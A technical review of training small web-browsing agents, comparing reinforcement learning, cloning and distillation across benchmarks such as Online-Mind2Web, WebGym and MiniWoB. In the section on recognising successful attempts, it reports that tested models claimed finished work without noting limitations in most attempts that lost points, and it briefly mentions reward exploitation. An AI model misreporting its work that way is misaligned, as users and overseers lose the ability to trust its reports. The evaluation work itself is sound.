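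A plausible explanation is that REINFORCE reinforces the model's written text as well as its commands. An agent that noted the first price and then answered correctly becomes more likely to note prices. The official prompt has no place for such notes, so training with it can't teach the agent to take them.

The numbers are less certain than the explanation. The 1.2-point gap before training is smaller than its standard error, and the 3.0-point gap after training is about 1.5 standard errors. The memory score is also an average of two runs, while the official prompt's score comes from one.

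The evidence that a new prompt alone couldn't replace training is much stronger. The best score without training was 27.4%, and the best with training was 42.9%. But this compares only two prompts, and a developer who tested dozens on the untrained model might have found a better one.

### The history the agent sees

The text the harness passes between steps can matter more than the wording of the instructions. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of their 4-billion-parameter agent from the same warm start, each with a different history and all with a 15-step limit. The table's first row gives the warm-started model's score before reinforcement learning.

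| What the agent saw | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text history, before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Full text history | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Full text history and a second screenshot | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No browser messages | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Without its earlier reasoning, the agent scored 23.7 points lower on Online-Mind2Web. It ended up below the warm-started model on both that benchmark and WebVoyager, so reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that without this reasoning, the agent has to plan from scratch at every step.

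The browser messages added 8.0 points on the same benchmark. To catch typing errors, the harness compares a field's contents with the text the agent typed and reports any difference, such as a field that now holds "New York, NY". The messages matter more when the agent puts several commands in one response, because it then has to work out which ones took effect. The harness gets this information from the page's code, so the agent does not work from the image alone.

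These ablations don't isolate the effect of the history, because each agent also trained with its own version of the history. The warm-start demonstrations also included the full text history, so the agent without earlier reasoning had first learned to rely on text that was then removed. An agent that had never seen such text might have done better. Testing each version before reinforcement learning would have separated the immediate drop in performance from the effect on learning.

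A harness can also add a lot of cost for little gain. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.3 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct, a difference of ten tasks out of 300. The Browser-Use run cost $1,577 and the SeeAct run cost $246, according to the Princeton leaderboard's pages for *Browser Use* and *SeeAct*. In SeeAct, a higher reasoning setting raised the cost to $326 without changing the score of 36.7%.

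### Several attempts at each task

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k independent attempts. Kar and colleagues measured it on Online-Mind2Web for their 8-billion-parameter model before and after training, which included demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per task | Untrained model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
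| 2 | 37.6% | 50.3% | 12.7 |
| 4 | 46.3% | 60.5% | 14.2 |
| 8 | 54.4% | 68.8% | 14.4 |

With two attempts, the untrained model nearly matched the trained model's single attempt, and with four it scored 7 points higher. By this measure, training helped slightly more than one extra attempt per task. But training and extra attempts can be combined, and the trained model stayed ahead whenever both models had the same number of attempts.

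Extra attempts help less than they would if every task were equally hard. If each task had a 28.6% chance of success, four attempts would solve 1 − 0.714⁴ = 74% of tasks. The untrained model solved 46.3% in four attempts, because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. It failed 46% of tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 31% for the trained model. Training therefore helped the agent solve some new tasks, as well as any it could already solve more reliably.

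Longer attempts are another way to use more computation. When Kar and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 30 steps, their trained model's single-attempt score rose from 32.6% to 39.2%, but the untrained model's score hardly changed. An untrained agent that is stuck after 15 steps tends to stay stuck. Extra steps can also stop helping a trained agent. Yang and colleagues raised the limit for their trained 8-billion-parameter agent from 30 to 50 steps, and its average over three benchmarks went from 68.7% to 69.2%.

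### Recognising the successful attempt

Repeated attempts reach the pass@k success rate only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A user who receives four different answers to the AirPods question has to know which one is right. Choosing at random gives the same success rate as a single attempt.

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, and a checker accepts 80% of its successes and 10% of its failures. The agent makes up to four independent attempts, submitting the first one the checker accepts, or the last one if the checker accepts none. It then submits a correct result about 74% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt and 87% for pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

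An imperfect judge can also inflate pass@k. If a benchmark's judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures, and its errors are independent across attempts, a task that the agent never solves has a 34% chance of counting as solved within four attempts and a 57% chance within eight. In practice, a judge probably gives the same wrong answer the same verdict each time, which would reduce the inflation.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a checker. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested commercial models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots, and a program checked the saved files item by item. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Repeated attempts would also have left many of the errors unfixed. For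 four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

Some tasks don't allow a second try. An agent can safely look up a price four times, but if it tries to book a flight four times, it may make four bookings.

Pass@k is a better measure of what an agent can sometimes do than of what a user would get from it. Kar and colleagues compare agents by total steps, and say that their model, at 58.9% over four attempts of 30 steps, approaches Google's computer-use model, at 60.8% with 100 steps. But Google's model had only one attempt, while theirs was scored on the best of four and reached 35.6% with one. The same caution applies to the pass@4 of over 90% that Yang and colleagues report on all three of their benchmarks, although their agent's single-attempt scores were already much higher.

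### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the WebGym test

The trained agent scored 42.9% on the *WebGym* test tasks, compared with 27.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 29.8%, but Bai and colleagues ran it on only 300 randomly chosen tasks to save money. GPT-4o scored 25.6% on those 300, so the sample was not unusually easy. The trained agent's lead of 13.1 points over GPT-5 is more than four standard errors.

The small model's lead over the OpenAI models holds in this setup, but the setup put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They could not give click coordinates accurately, so the harness drew numbered marks on the buttons and links in each screenshot, and the models chose a number. They could not click an element without a mark, and the marks can cover parts of the page. Both models also used the memory prompt written for Qwen3-VL unchanged, while the small model had tens of thousands of attempts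 to adapt to it.

Results on Online-Mind2Web suggest that the setup held GPT-5 back. Yang and colleagues list published scores for both OpenAI models on that benchmark, also with numbered marks but with up to 100 steps. GPT-5 solved 57.7% of the tasks and GPT-4o 34.6%, a gap of 23 points, compared with 4 points on the 300 *WebGym* tasks. The tasks and judges also differ, so the setup may not fully explain why the gap is larger.

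GPT-5's score also depends heavily on its harness. It solved 41.9% of Online-Mind2Web tasks when it worked from the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's elements, and was limited to 30 steps. Its two scores on that benchmark differ by nearly 16 points, about as much as the whole gain from training in *WebGym*.

A comparison within one harness is more informative. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-235B, from the same model family as their agent, in the harness they used for training, with the same 30-step limit. Without further training, it averaged 62.3% over the three benchmarks. Their 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 39.3% to 68.4% with a warm start and reinforcement learning, outscoring the larger model, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters. On Online-Mind2Web, however, its lead was 3.3 points, less than one standard error.

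### Where small trained agents stand in late 2026

Yang and colleagues described their agent as competitive with proprietary systems based on comparisons with models from 2024 and 2025. Newer commercial systems score far higher on Online-Mind2Web. The top four rows of the table come from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | Source |
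|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud, a commercial service | 97.0% | Steel.dev |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Browser Protocol | 90.5% | Steel.dev |
| TinyFish, a commercial service | 90.0% | Steel.dev |
| OpenWebRL-8B, trained, 50 steps | 69.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| OpenWebRL-4B, trained, 30 steps | 67.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Weblica-8B, trained, 30 steps | 39.2% | Kar and colleagues |

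The best small agents are therefore 20 to 30 points behind the leaders, though the exact gap is uncertain because the judges differ. Steel.dev warns that OpenAI's score can't be compared directly with Browser Use Cloud's because it came from a different judge, and that OpenAI has not published the raw data. The results for all 300 tasks are public for the Claude and TinyFish entries. Scores reported for the same product can also differ. Kar and colleagues list Navigator, a commercial agent from Yutori, at 64.7%, while *BrowserForge* (2026), a project that collects demonstrations for training web agents, lists it at 78.7%.

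Benchmarks can also fail attempts that deserved to pass. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the evaluator had rejected a valid solution. If that rate held for Online-Mind2Web, correcting the errors would add about 5 points to the score of an agent at 67% and half a point to that of an agent at 97%, which would narrow the gap between them from 30 points to about 25.

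The leaders' scores don't show that prompting beats training, because the companies behind GPT-5.4 and Claude had already trained these models at great expense, probably on computer use as well. The comparison is mostly between a large model that someone else has trained and a small one that a research group can train itself.

In Artificial Analysis's office test, which gave partial credit for unfinished work, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five of the tested models, including Terra and Opus, lost points mainly by misreading the screen and none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Opus scored slightly higher when it edited the files with code, which cost $0.94 per attempt compared with $2.90 in the browser.

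Office software is a favorable environment for an agent because the site doesn't block it and the layout is familiar. Top scores were much lower on some other browser tests. In mid-2026, Steel.dev listed 51.9% on HealthAdminBench, by Claude Mythos 5, and 33.3% on ClawBench, by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

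## How do the gains compare with learning from a stronger model's demonstrations?

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the rollouts of a stronger one (the teacher). Yang et al. and Kar et al. both used it as a supervised warm start before reinforcement learning, so part of their agents' improvement comes from a teacher.

### Whose successes the trainer keeps

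Yang and colleagues built their warm start by running a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family as their agent on 15,601 tasks, four times each, and having GPT-4.1 judge the results. They kept the shortest successful rollout for each task on one group of popular websites and limited the number of tasks per site, which left 412 rollouts on 70 websites. Kar and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher, discarded the rollouts that their judge rejected, and trained on the remaining 51,700.

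Training then works as in *WebGym*, so cloning filtered demonstrations uses the task reward just as REINFORCE does. The two methods differ in which model produced the successful attempts.

The derivation of REINFORCE requires rollouts sampled from the model being trained. If the rollouts come from a teacher, the same update no longer estimates the gradient of the student's success rate. It instead trains the student to imitate the teacher's successful rollouts, and learning stops once the student matches them.

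On hard tasks, a teacher needs far fewer attempts than the student to produce a success. If the student solves a task 1% of the time and the teacher 50%, two attempts by the teacher produce as many successes on average as 100 by the student. The teacher's accepted rollouts also include a smaller share of failures. With the hypothetical judge from the section on judging, failures make up about a quarter of the accepted rollouts for an agent that succeeds 26% of the time, but 7% for a teacher that succeeds 62% of the time.

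Filtering can even make the student better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher clicks "Compare" half the time and succeeds exactly when it does. Every rollout that passes the filter contains the click, so a perfect imitator would succeed every time. But filtering can't help with tasks that the teacher never solves.

### Why a copied agent drifts

In the AirPods task, a competent teacher goes straight to the product pages, so its demonstrations never show Apple's support section. A student that clicks "Support" by mistake reaches a page its training did not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from anything the teacher did.

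*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes this problem using a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell. If a cloned student errs with probability ε per step on familiar pages, its total error over T steps can grow as ε × T². If training also covers the pages the student itself reaches, the growth is closer to ε × T.

If ε is 2% and a student gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it takes an average of 1.7 wrong steps in a 13-step task and 7.7 in a 30-step task. A student that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.26 and 0.6.

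Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the student trains on pages it reached itself. But REINFORCE can only strengthen a recovery that the student sometimes makes, so it can't teach the student to go back from the support page if the student never does so in its rollouts.

Cloning also trains the student to imitate the teacher's wording. Ishmam and Marino measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The teacher's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own writing, and up to ten times in the reasoning parts. Training adjusts the model most strongly on unlikely tokens, and the action that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, so most of the update went toward matching the teacher's wording.

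Leaving out the reasoning made cloning much less effective in Ishmam and Marino's experiment. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 9.7% of test tasks when trained to copy only the actions, compared with 29.8% when trained to copy the whole response. Their agent sees only the latest page and its own earlier responses, so it needs to have learned to write useful notes.

### Letting the teacher score the student's own steps

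On-policy distillation addresses the drift by having the student attempt the task and write its own responses. For each token, the teacher receives the same history and computes how likely it would have been to write that token. The trainer then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one common version, each token gets the weight

log T(token) − log π(token)

where T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. The update has the same form as REINFORCE, with this number in place of the reward. *MAGA* (2026), on merging agents for different platforms into one, calls it the distillation advantage.

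Suppose the student clicks "Support" on Apple's home page with probability 0.3 and the teacher would with probability 0.01. The click gets a weight of log(0.01 / 0.3) = −3.4, whether or not the attempt later succeeds. If the student clicks the right menu entry with probability 0.6 and the teacher would with probability 0.95, that click gets +0.46. Detecting that the detour was harmful took roughly 200 attempts with the task reward alone, while the teacher's score has the right sign on the first visit, provided that the teacher is right.

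The method needs the teacher's probability for each token, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. The strongest commercial models usually meet neither condition. The teacher also has to process every step the student takes, which takes more compute than judging each attempt once. Without a task reward, the training doesn't push the student to outperform the teacher.

Agents that operate a screen pose a further difficulty because a click takes only a few tokens after a long passage of reasoning. According to *MAGA*, plain on-policy distillation therefore gives the action too little supervision. *MAGA* skips responses that are already fully correct and gives the teacher a hint during training. *LiteGUI* (2026) gives the teacher, but not the student, a list of valid actions that people have checked. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) uses no larger model.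 Its teacher is the student itself with extra guidance in its input, and the method beat the others tested on the AndroidWorld and MobileWorld benchmarks.

In *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that read their own history as images, which takes fewer tokens than text. In 10,000 identical situations, such an agent and one that read the same history as text chose different types of action 29% of the time. The researchers therefore used the text-reading agent as the teacher. The image-reading student first trained on the teacher's successful rollouts, and the teacher then scored the student's own steps during GRPO. The student beat an earlier image-reading agent by 3.4 to 5.0 points on search questions and by about 15 points in a household simulation.

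### What each stage added in OpenWebRL

Yang and colleagues report scores for their 4-billion-parameter agent before any training, after training on the 412 demonstrations, and after reinforcement learning. The last row gives the teacher's scores in the same harness.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
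| Student, after 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Student, after reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Teacher (235 billion parameters) | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The demonstrations added 12.7 points to the student's average, and reinforcement learning added another 16.4. Reinforcement learning took the student from 10 points behind its teacher to 6.1 points ahead, a lead of about 2.5 standard errors. This does not mean the small student model is more capable in general, since it had about 54,000 attempts in this harness and the teacher had no training in it.

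How much each stage adds depends on the order of the stages. On Online-Mind2Web, the demonstrations added 15 points when they came first. When Yang and colleagues skipped them and began reinforcement learning from the untrained model, the success rate stayed about 10 points lower throughout training, not counting attempts that the website or browser cut short. Both runs reached similar training rewards, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference. The gap was widest on hard tasks, which the next section covers.

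An 8-billion-parameter version went from 48.0% to 56.7% after about 900 demonstrations, then to 68.7%. Its lead over the smaller model shrank from 8.7 points at the start to 0.3 at the end. Model size therefore made little difference to the final result, possibly because both agents were approaching the limit of what this training set or these websites allow.

To produce the 412 demonstrations, the much larger teacher model attempted each of 15,601 tasks four times. Those 62,404 attempts are more than the student made during reinforcement learning, and judging them would have cost up to about $790 at the training judge's price per call. But a team repeating the method could use far fewer, since four attempts at each of the 412 selected tasks would be only 1,648.

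### When more demonstrations made a worse agent

Yang and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning from four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model that had done different amounts of imitation: one with no demonstrations, one trained on the 412 demonstrations once, one trained on them three times, and one trained on 1,900 demonstrations three times. All three models trained on demonstrations did better than the one trained on none. The model trained on 1,900 started fairly strong, but its improvement soon levelled off, and it finished below the one that had seen 412 three times.

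The larger set of demonstrations also covered a broader range of tasks, and the researchers selected its rollouts less strictly. The larger set was worse, but the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from the effects of these other differences.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *WEBAGENT-R1* with a 3-billion-parameter agent that reads the code of web pages as text. They trained one version by behavior cloning on ordinary demonstrations and another on demonstrations with long written reasoning. The long-reasoning version completed more tasks after cloning (24.5% against 20.0%) but fewer after reinforcement learning (30.3% against 33.9%). Each difference is only six or seven of the 165 test tasks, so either could be due to chance.

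Both papers offer a similar explanation, that heavy imitation leaves the model less able to explore. This fits how GRPO works. A student that has copied its teacher closely may make nearly the same attempt five times, and a group of attempts with identical outcomes adds nothing to the update. Counting the groups with mixed outcomes for each starting model would test the explanation.

### How much a weak model needs the teacher

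Reinforcement learning works for some models only after a warm start. Wei and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate 9,460 public demonstrations, then trained them with GRPO on 647 tasks on WebArena's self-hosted sites.

| Model | Untrained | After cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

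Without the cloning step, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly from 6.1% during training. It often wrote incomplete commands, such as a click with no target, so it rarely earned a reward.

The group calculation from the section on noisy updates shows why a low starting point is damaging. If every task had a 6.1% chance of success, 73% of groups of five would contain no successes. At 32.0%, the score of Yang and colleagues' untrained model on Online-Mind2Web, the share would be 15%. That model could learn without demonstrations, although its final score was lower.

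Kar and colleagues tested training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning, and the two in sequence at three model sizes on Online-Mind2Web. Each stage helped on its own, but demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning worked best at every size. The combination raised success from 13.3% to 24.1% at 2 billion parameters, from 23.2% to 35.2% at 4 billion and from 28.6% to 39.2% at 8 billion. Reinforcement learning supplied more than half of each of these gains.

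They also found that the warm start was critical for the smaller models but helped the larger ones less. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' results, in which an untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved too few tasks to supply its own examples.

More demonstrations did not bring a larger gain. Kar and colleagues used 125 times as many as Yang and colleagues, but their warm start added less than 6 points on Online-Mind2Web at 4 billion parameters, compared with 15 for Yang and colleagues. Kar and colleagues' weaker teacher may be one reason, and the starting models also differed.

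### Agents trained only on demonstrations

Some developers rely on imitation alone and collect far more demonstrations. Microsoft's Fara-7B learned from 145,000 rollouts generated by several cooperating agents. MolmoWeb, an open agent in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned from about 278,000, including more than 30,000 recorded by people. The table compares their published scores with those of agents that also trained on their own rollouts.

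| Agent | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | Step limit | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 145,000 | No | 100 | 34.1% | 26.2% | Yang and colleagues; Kar and colleagues |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 278,000 | No | 100 | 35.3% | 42.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| OpenWebRL-4B, warm start only | 412 | No | 30 | 47.0% | 48.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Weblica-8B | 51,700 | Yes | 30 | 39.2% | 34.2% | Kar and colleagues |
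| OpenWebRL-4B | 412 | Yes | 30 | 67.0% | 64.0% | Yang and colleagues |

Reinforcement learning leads by more than 30 points on Online-Mind2Web, but much of that apparent advantage comes from a newer base model and a better harness. The third row also includes an agent trained on 412 demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, which beats MolmoWeb-8B by 11.7 points. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with no further training averages 48.0% over the three benchmarks when it writes out long reasoning, more than Fara-7B's 44.6%.

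Other figures support the opposite conclusion equally well. MolmoWeb-8B scores 78.2% on WebVoyager, 4 points above the fully trained OpenWebRL-4B. It also averages 42.4% on the three live benchmarks that Kar and colleagues used, compared with 35.6% for a single attempt by their agent. MolmoWeb had more than three times as many steps and up to ten retries per task. Neither table shows which training method is better.

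Large sets of demonstrations also bring back the problem of assigning credit to individual steps. A successful teacher may have taken a detour, and cloning the whole rollout teaches the student to take it too. WebSTAR, which Yang and colleagues list as step-filtered fine-tuning, uses a judge to filter steps. Yang and colleagues address the problem more simply by keeping the shortest successful rollout, since a rollout with a detour is usually longer.

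### Tests with the same model and the same teacher

Ishmam and Marino ran one of the fairer comparisons. They trained the same three base models in several ways, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher throughout. They tested the agents on TimeWarp, a set of self-hosted websites with versions from different eras of the internet. The agents read a text outline of each page instead of a screenshot.

| Training | Qwen 3.5, 4B | Qwen 3.5, 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
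|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Cloning the teacher's successes | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| GRPO with the task reward | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Teacher takes over after the student's mistake | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| Teacher rewrites the student's failed steps | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Each trained score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so GRPO and cloning were level on both Qwen models, and cloning was clearly better on Gemma. These results are much less favourable to reinforcement learning than those on live sites. The comparison holds the models and the teacher fixed, but GRPO's result also depends on how many attempts its agents were allowed, because a short run would make the method look weak.

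WebKD, the method in the last row, combines a text-only teacher with the student's own pages. The student first clones the teacher, then attempts the training tasks. GPT-5.5 reads each failed attempt and picks the earliest wrong step. From that step on, it rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action for each page the student saw, using three examples to imitate the student's style. The browser never carries out the rewritten steps. They serve only as training text, so the method does not need the teacher's probabilities.

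With the same training objective, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 33.0% when the teacher wrote in its own style and 41.1% when the teacher copied the student's style. The choice of teacher mattered as much as the style. The student reached 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 in the same role and 26.9% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest improvements were in checking steps and answers and in getting out of loops. A competent teacher seldom gets stuck in a loop, so its own demonstrations probably contain few examples of escaping one.

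All of these students remain far below GPT-5.5, which solved 70.9% of the same tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, no method reached 8%, though WebKD scored roughly twice as high as the best alternative for the 9-billion-parameter student. A method's advantage on imitation sites can carry over to the live web even when its success rate there is too low to be of much use.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) provides the missing budget comparison, though for text agents. After initial cloning, the student attempts a task, and the teacher takes over at a random step for a few turns. The trainer adds those turns to the demonstrations and trains the student again. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 50.4% using the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, including the price of the teacher's calls. Starting from the same model,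 GRPO needed 1.67 hours to pass that score, and Dr. GRPO needed 2.09.

The hours are those needed to reach one modest score, so they don't show which method would score higher with a large budget. The search tasks also had at most five turns, which should suit reinforcement learning because the single reward at the end had to cover only a few steps.

The short takeovers also beat extra demonstrations on command-line tasks, where three teacher turns, starting from situations the student had reached, produced a better agent than any number of full demonstrations up to 15,209 and cut the teacher's cost by 83%. The drift argument predicts this result, since more demonstrations only repeat situations that the teacher creates. In the household simulation, where the researchers could read the teacher's probabilities, the takeovers also beat on-policy distillation. They reached 77.2% on unfamiliar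 rooms with 0.67 GPU-hours, while distillation peaked at 72.9% in a run of 9.9 GPU-hours.

For web agents, *When and What to Teach* (2026) counts how often the trainer asks the teacher for help. On MiniWoB, an agent trained with plain fine-tuning solved 29 of 125 tasks, using 95 teacher calls. With a stronger training method, the agent solved 44.5 on average, using 76.5 calls. Adding rules for when to ask cut the calls to 63.5, but tasks solved fell to 40.5.

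A trainer can also use the teacher's scores and the task reward together. *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals separately and combined, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO. In the combined method, the teacher summarizes each finished attempt and its outcome as a one-line rule, and the trainer measures how the rule changes the teacher's probability of each action. In a successful attempt, only actions that the rule makes more likely count, and in a failed attempt, only those it makes less likely. The trainer weights the distillation by these changes and adds it to the GRPO update.

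The table shows the success rates for a student with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Training | Household simulation | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| On-policy distillation alone | 29.8% | 0.8% |
| GRPO alone | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Weighted distillation and GRPO | 56.9% | 58.6% |
| The teacher | 43.4% | 46.1% |

Plain distillation was better than GRPO in the household simulation but useless in WebShop. Combining the two methods beat either alone, and the resulting student outperformed its teacher on both tasks, as Yang and colleagues' agent did on live websites. With a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter student, the combination's lead over GRPO shrank from 39 points to 21 in the household simulation and from 48 to 15 in WebShop. Both published WebShop scores for the larger student before training are identical to the teacher's. This looks like a copying error, so the smaller student's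 figures are safer to rely on.

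## What do agents learn from a success signal, and what does it fail to teach?

Web agents trained on their own attempts waste fewer steps, finish sooner and write more about the obstacles they meet, but their pointing hardly improves. They learn nothing directly from tasks they never solve, and nothing about side effects that the judge doesn't check for.

### How behaviour changes during training

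In *WebGym*, the untrained model often repeated an action while the page stayed the same. It got stuck this way when asked to find the product code of a laminate benchtop on an Australian website, a task the trained agent solved. Bai and colleagues tracked the share of steps that left the screenshot unchanged. REINFORCE alone cut this share substantially but not to zero, so they added the filter that skips such steps.

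A success signal works well for teaching agents to avoid useless repetition. Such repetition uses up steps, and an attempt that runs out of steps fails, so successful attempts contain less of it than failed ones.

Yang and colleagues studied their 4-billion-parameter agent in more detail by searching its written reasoning for phrases, such as "I've tried" or "CAPTCHA", that mark four patterns: summarising earlier attempts, diagnosing a blocked page, planning a retry, and checking the user's conditions one by one.

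| Measure | Start of reinforcement learning | After 80 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,900 | 7,900 |
| Share of steps that summarise earlier attempts | 14.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of steps that diagnose a blocked page | 14.2% | 23.7% |
| Tokens in a step that summarises | 332 | 542 |
| Tokens in a step that diagnoses a blocked page | 273 | 440 |
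| Tokens in a step with none of the four patterns | 282 | 325 |

Attempts became shorter overall, but the agent wrote about 60% more text on difficult steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to write more where the text matters.

The rising shares of steps spent on summaries and on diagnosing blocked pages are weaker evidence. Summaries rose from 14.5% to 21.4% of steps, while the average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. That works out to about 2.0 summary steps per attempt at the start and 1.9 later. The same calculation for diagnosing blocked pages gives about 2.0 and 2.1. If these averages describe the same attempts, the agent summarised and diagnosed about as often per attempt throughout, and the shares rose because it took fewer steps of other kinds. Some of those steps may have gone because the agent put more commands into each response.

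All four patterns also appeared early in training. Yang and colleagues say that later training amplified them and did not introduce entirely new kinds of reasoning. They searched for fixed phrases, though, so they could have missed a new pattern expressed in other words.

Training improved pointing much less than performance on web tasks. Kar and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks that ask a model to locate an element in a screenshot. Its scores rose from 82.9% to 83.7%, from 94.0% to 94.5% and from 54.7% to 55.3%, while its average on live web tasks rose by 10.8 points, which they attribute to better navigation. The third benchmark uses high-resolution screens from professional software, and its small gain can't be explained by scores already being near the maximum. The training data contained no pointing exercises, and one reward at the end of a task gives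 little information about whether a particular click was a few pixels off.

### Tasks the agent never solves

A task that the agent fails every time contributes nothing to the update under either success-only REINFORCE or GRPO, so the agent needs at least one success by chance. If it solves a task 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Five attempts, the group size Yang and colleagues use, include one only about 5% of the time.

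Long tasks quickly reach such low success rates because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a task depends on three unusual moves and the agent makes each with a probability of 10%, it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. If a few demonstrations raise each probability to 30%, it succeeds 27 times in 1,000, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

This probably explains much of the benefit of the warm start in *OpenWebRL*. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning raised the score of the agent first trained on 412 demonstrations by 22.3 points, but raised the raw model's score by only 2.3. The raw model improved mostly on easy and medium tasks. Hard tasks are only part of the 300-task benchmark, so each gain could be off by several points.

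More random practice only partly substitutes for demonstrations. Developers can make unlikely tokens more common by raising the sampling temperature. Suppose success needs one move that the model makes 1% of the time and twelve ordinary steps that it gets right 95% of the time each. The success rate is then 0.5%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the rare move's probability to 4.5% but lowers each ordinary step's to 88%, so the success rate rises only to 0.9%.

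Yang and colleagues' penalty for malformed commands is an exception to the rule that failures teach nothing. If some failed attempts in a group score −1 and the others 0, the difference in rewards produces an update. The update teaches the agent to write commands that the browser can execute, which may help it reach a first success but doesn't show it how to solve the task.

An agent can still improve on a task it has never solved by learning from other tasks, as the *WebGym* agent probably did on the few hard test tasks it solved. Such improvement depends on how much the hard tasks have in common with easier ones.

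### A controlled test on miniature web pages

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GRPO adds skill to a small web agent that has already had supervised training. The researchers used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MiniWoB, and in the main experiment the agent read each page as text. They tested it on five versions each of 11 tasks, or 55 episodes, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token). MiniWoB can reproduce a page exactly, so they could compare agents on identical episodes.

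The supervised agent solved 27 of the 55 episodes (49.1%). Gan and colleagues then ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate, the random seed, the starting model, the clipping limit and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nine runs left the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, six degraded it and three destroyed it. The table shows runs that started from the supervised agent and had no drift penalty. The second-to-last row combines three runs, and the last row combines two.

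| Learning rate | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 49.1% | |
| 0.000003 | 52.7% | +3.6 points |
| 0.000005 | 49.1% | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 33.3% | about −15 points |
| 0.00002 | 0.0% | −49.1 points |

The best result was two more solved episodes than the supervised agent, with a 95% interval of 0 to 10.9 points. With 25 versions of each task, one setting appeared to gain 5.1 points, but when Gan and colleagues repeated its training with six random seeds, the average was 49.7%. Larger groups of 16 or 32 attempts did not help. Gradually warming up the learning rate prevented some of the damage but brought no gain.

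The damaged agents failed because they could no longer write valid commands, which accounted for 63% of episodes at the middle learning rate and 98% at the highest. They almost never ended tasks early to exploit the reward. With the drift penalty, an agent trained at the highest rate solved exactly the same episodes as the supervised agent, so the penalty prevented the harm but produced no improvement.

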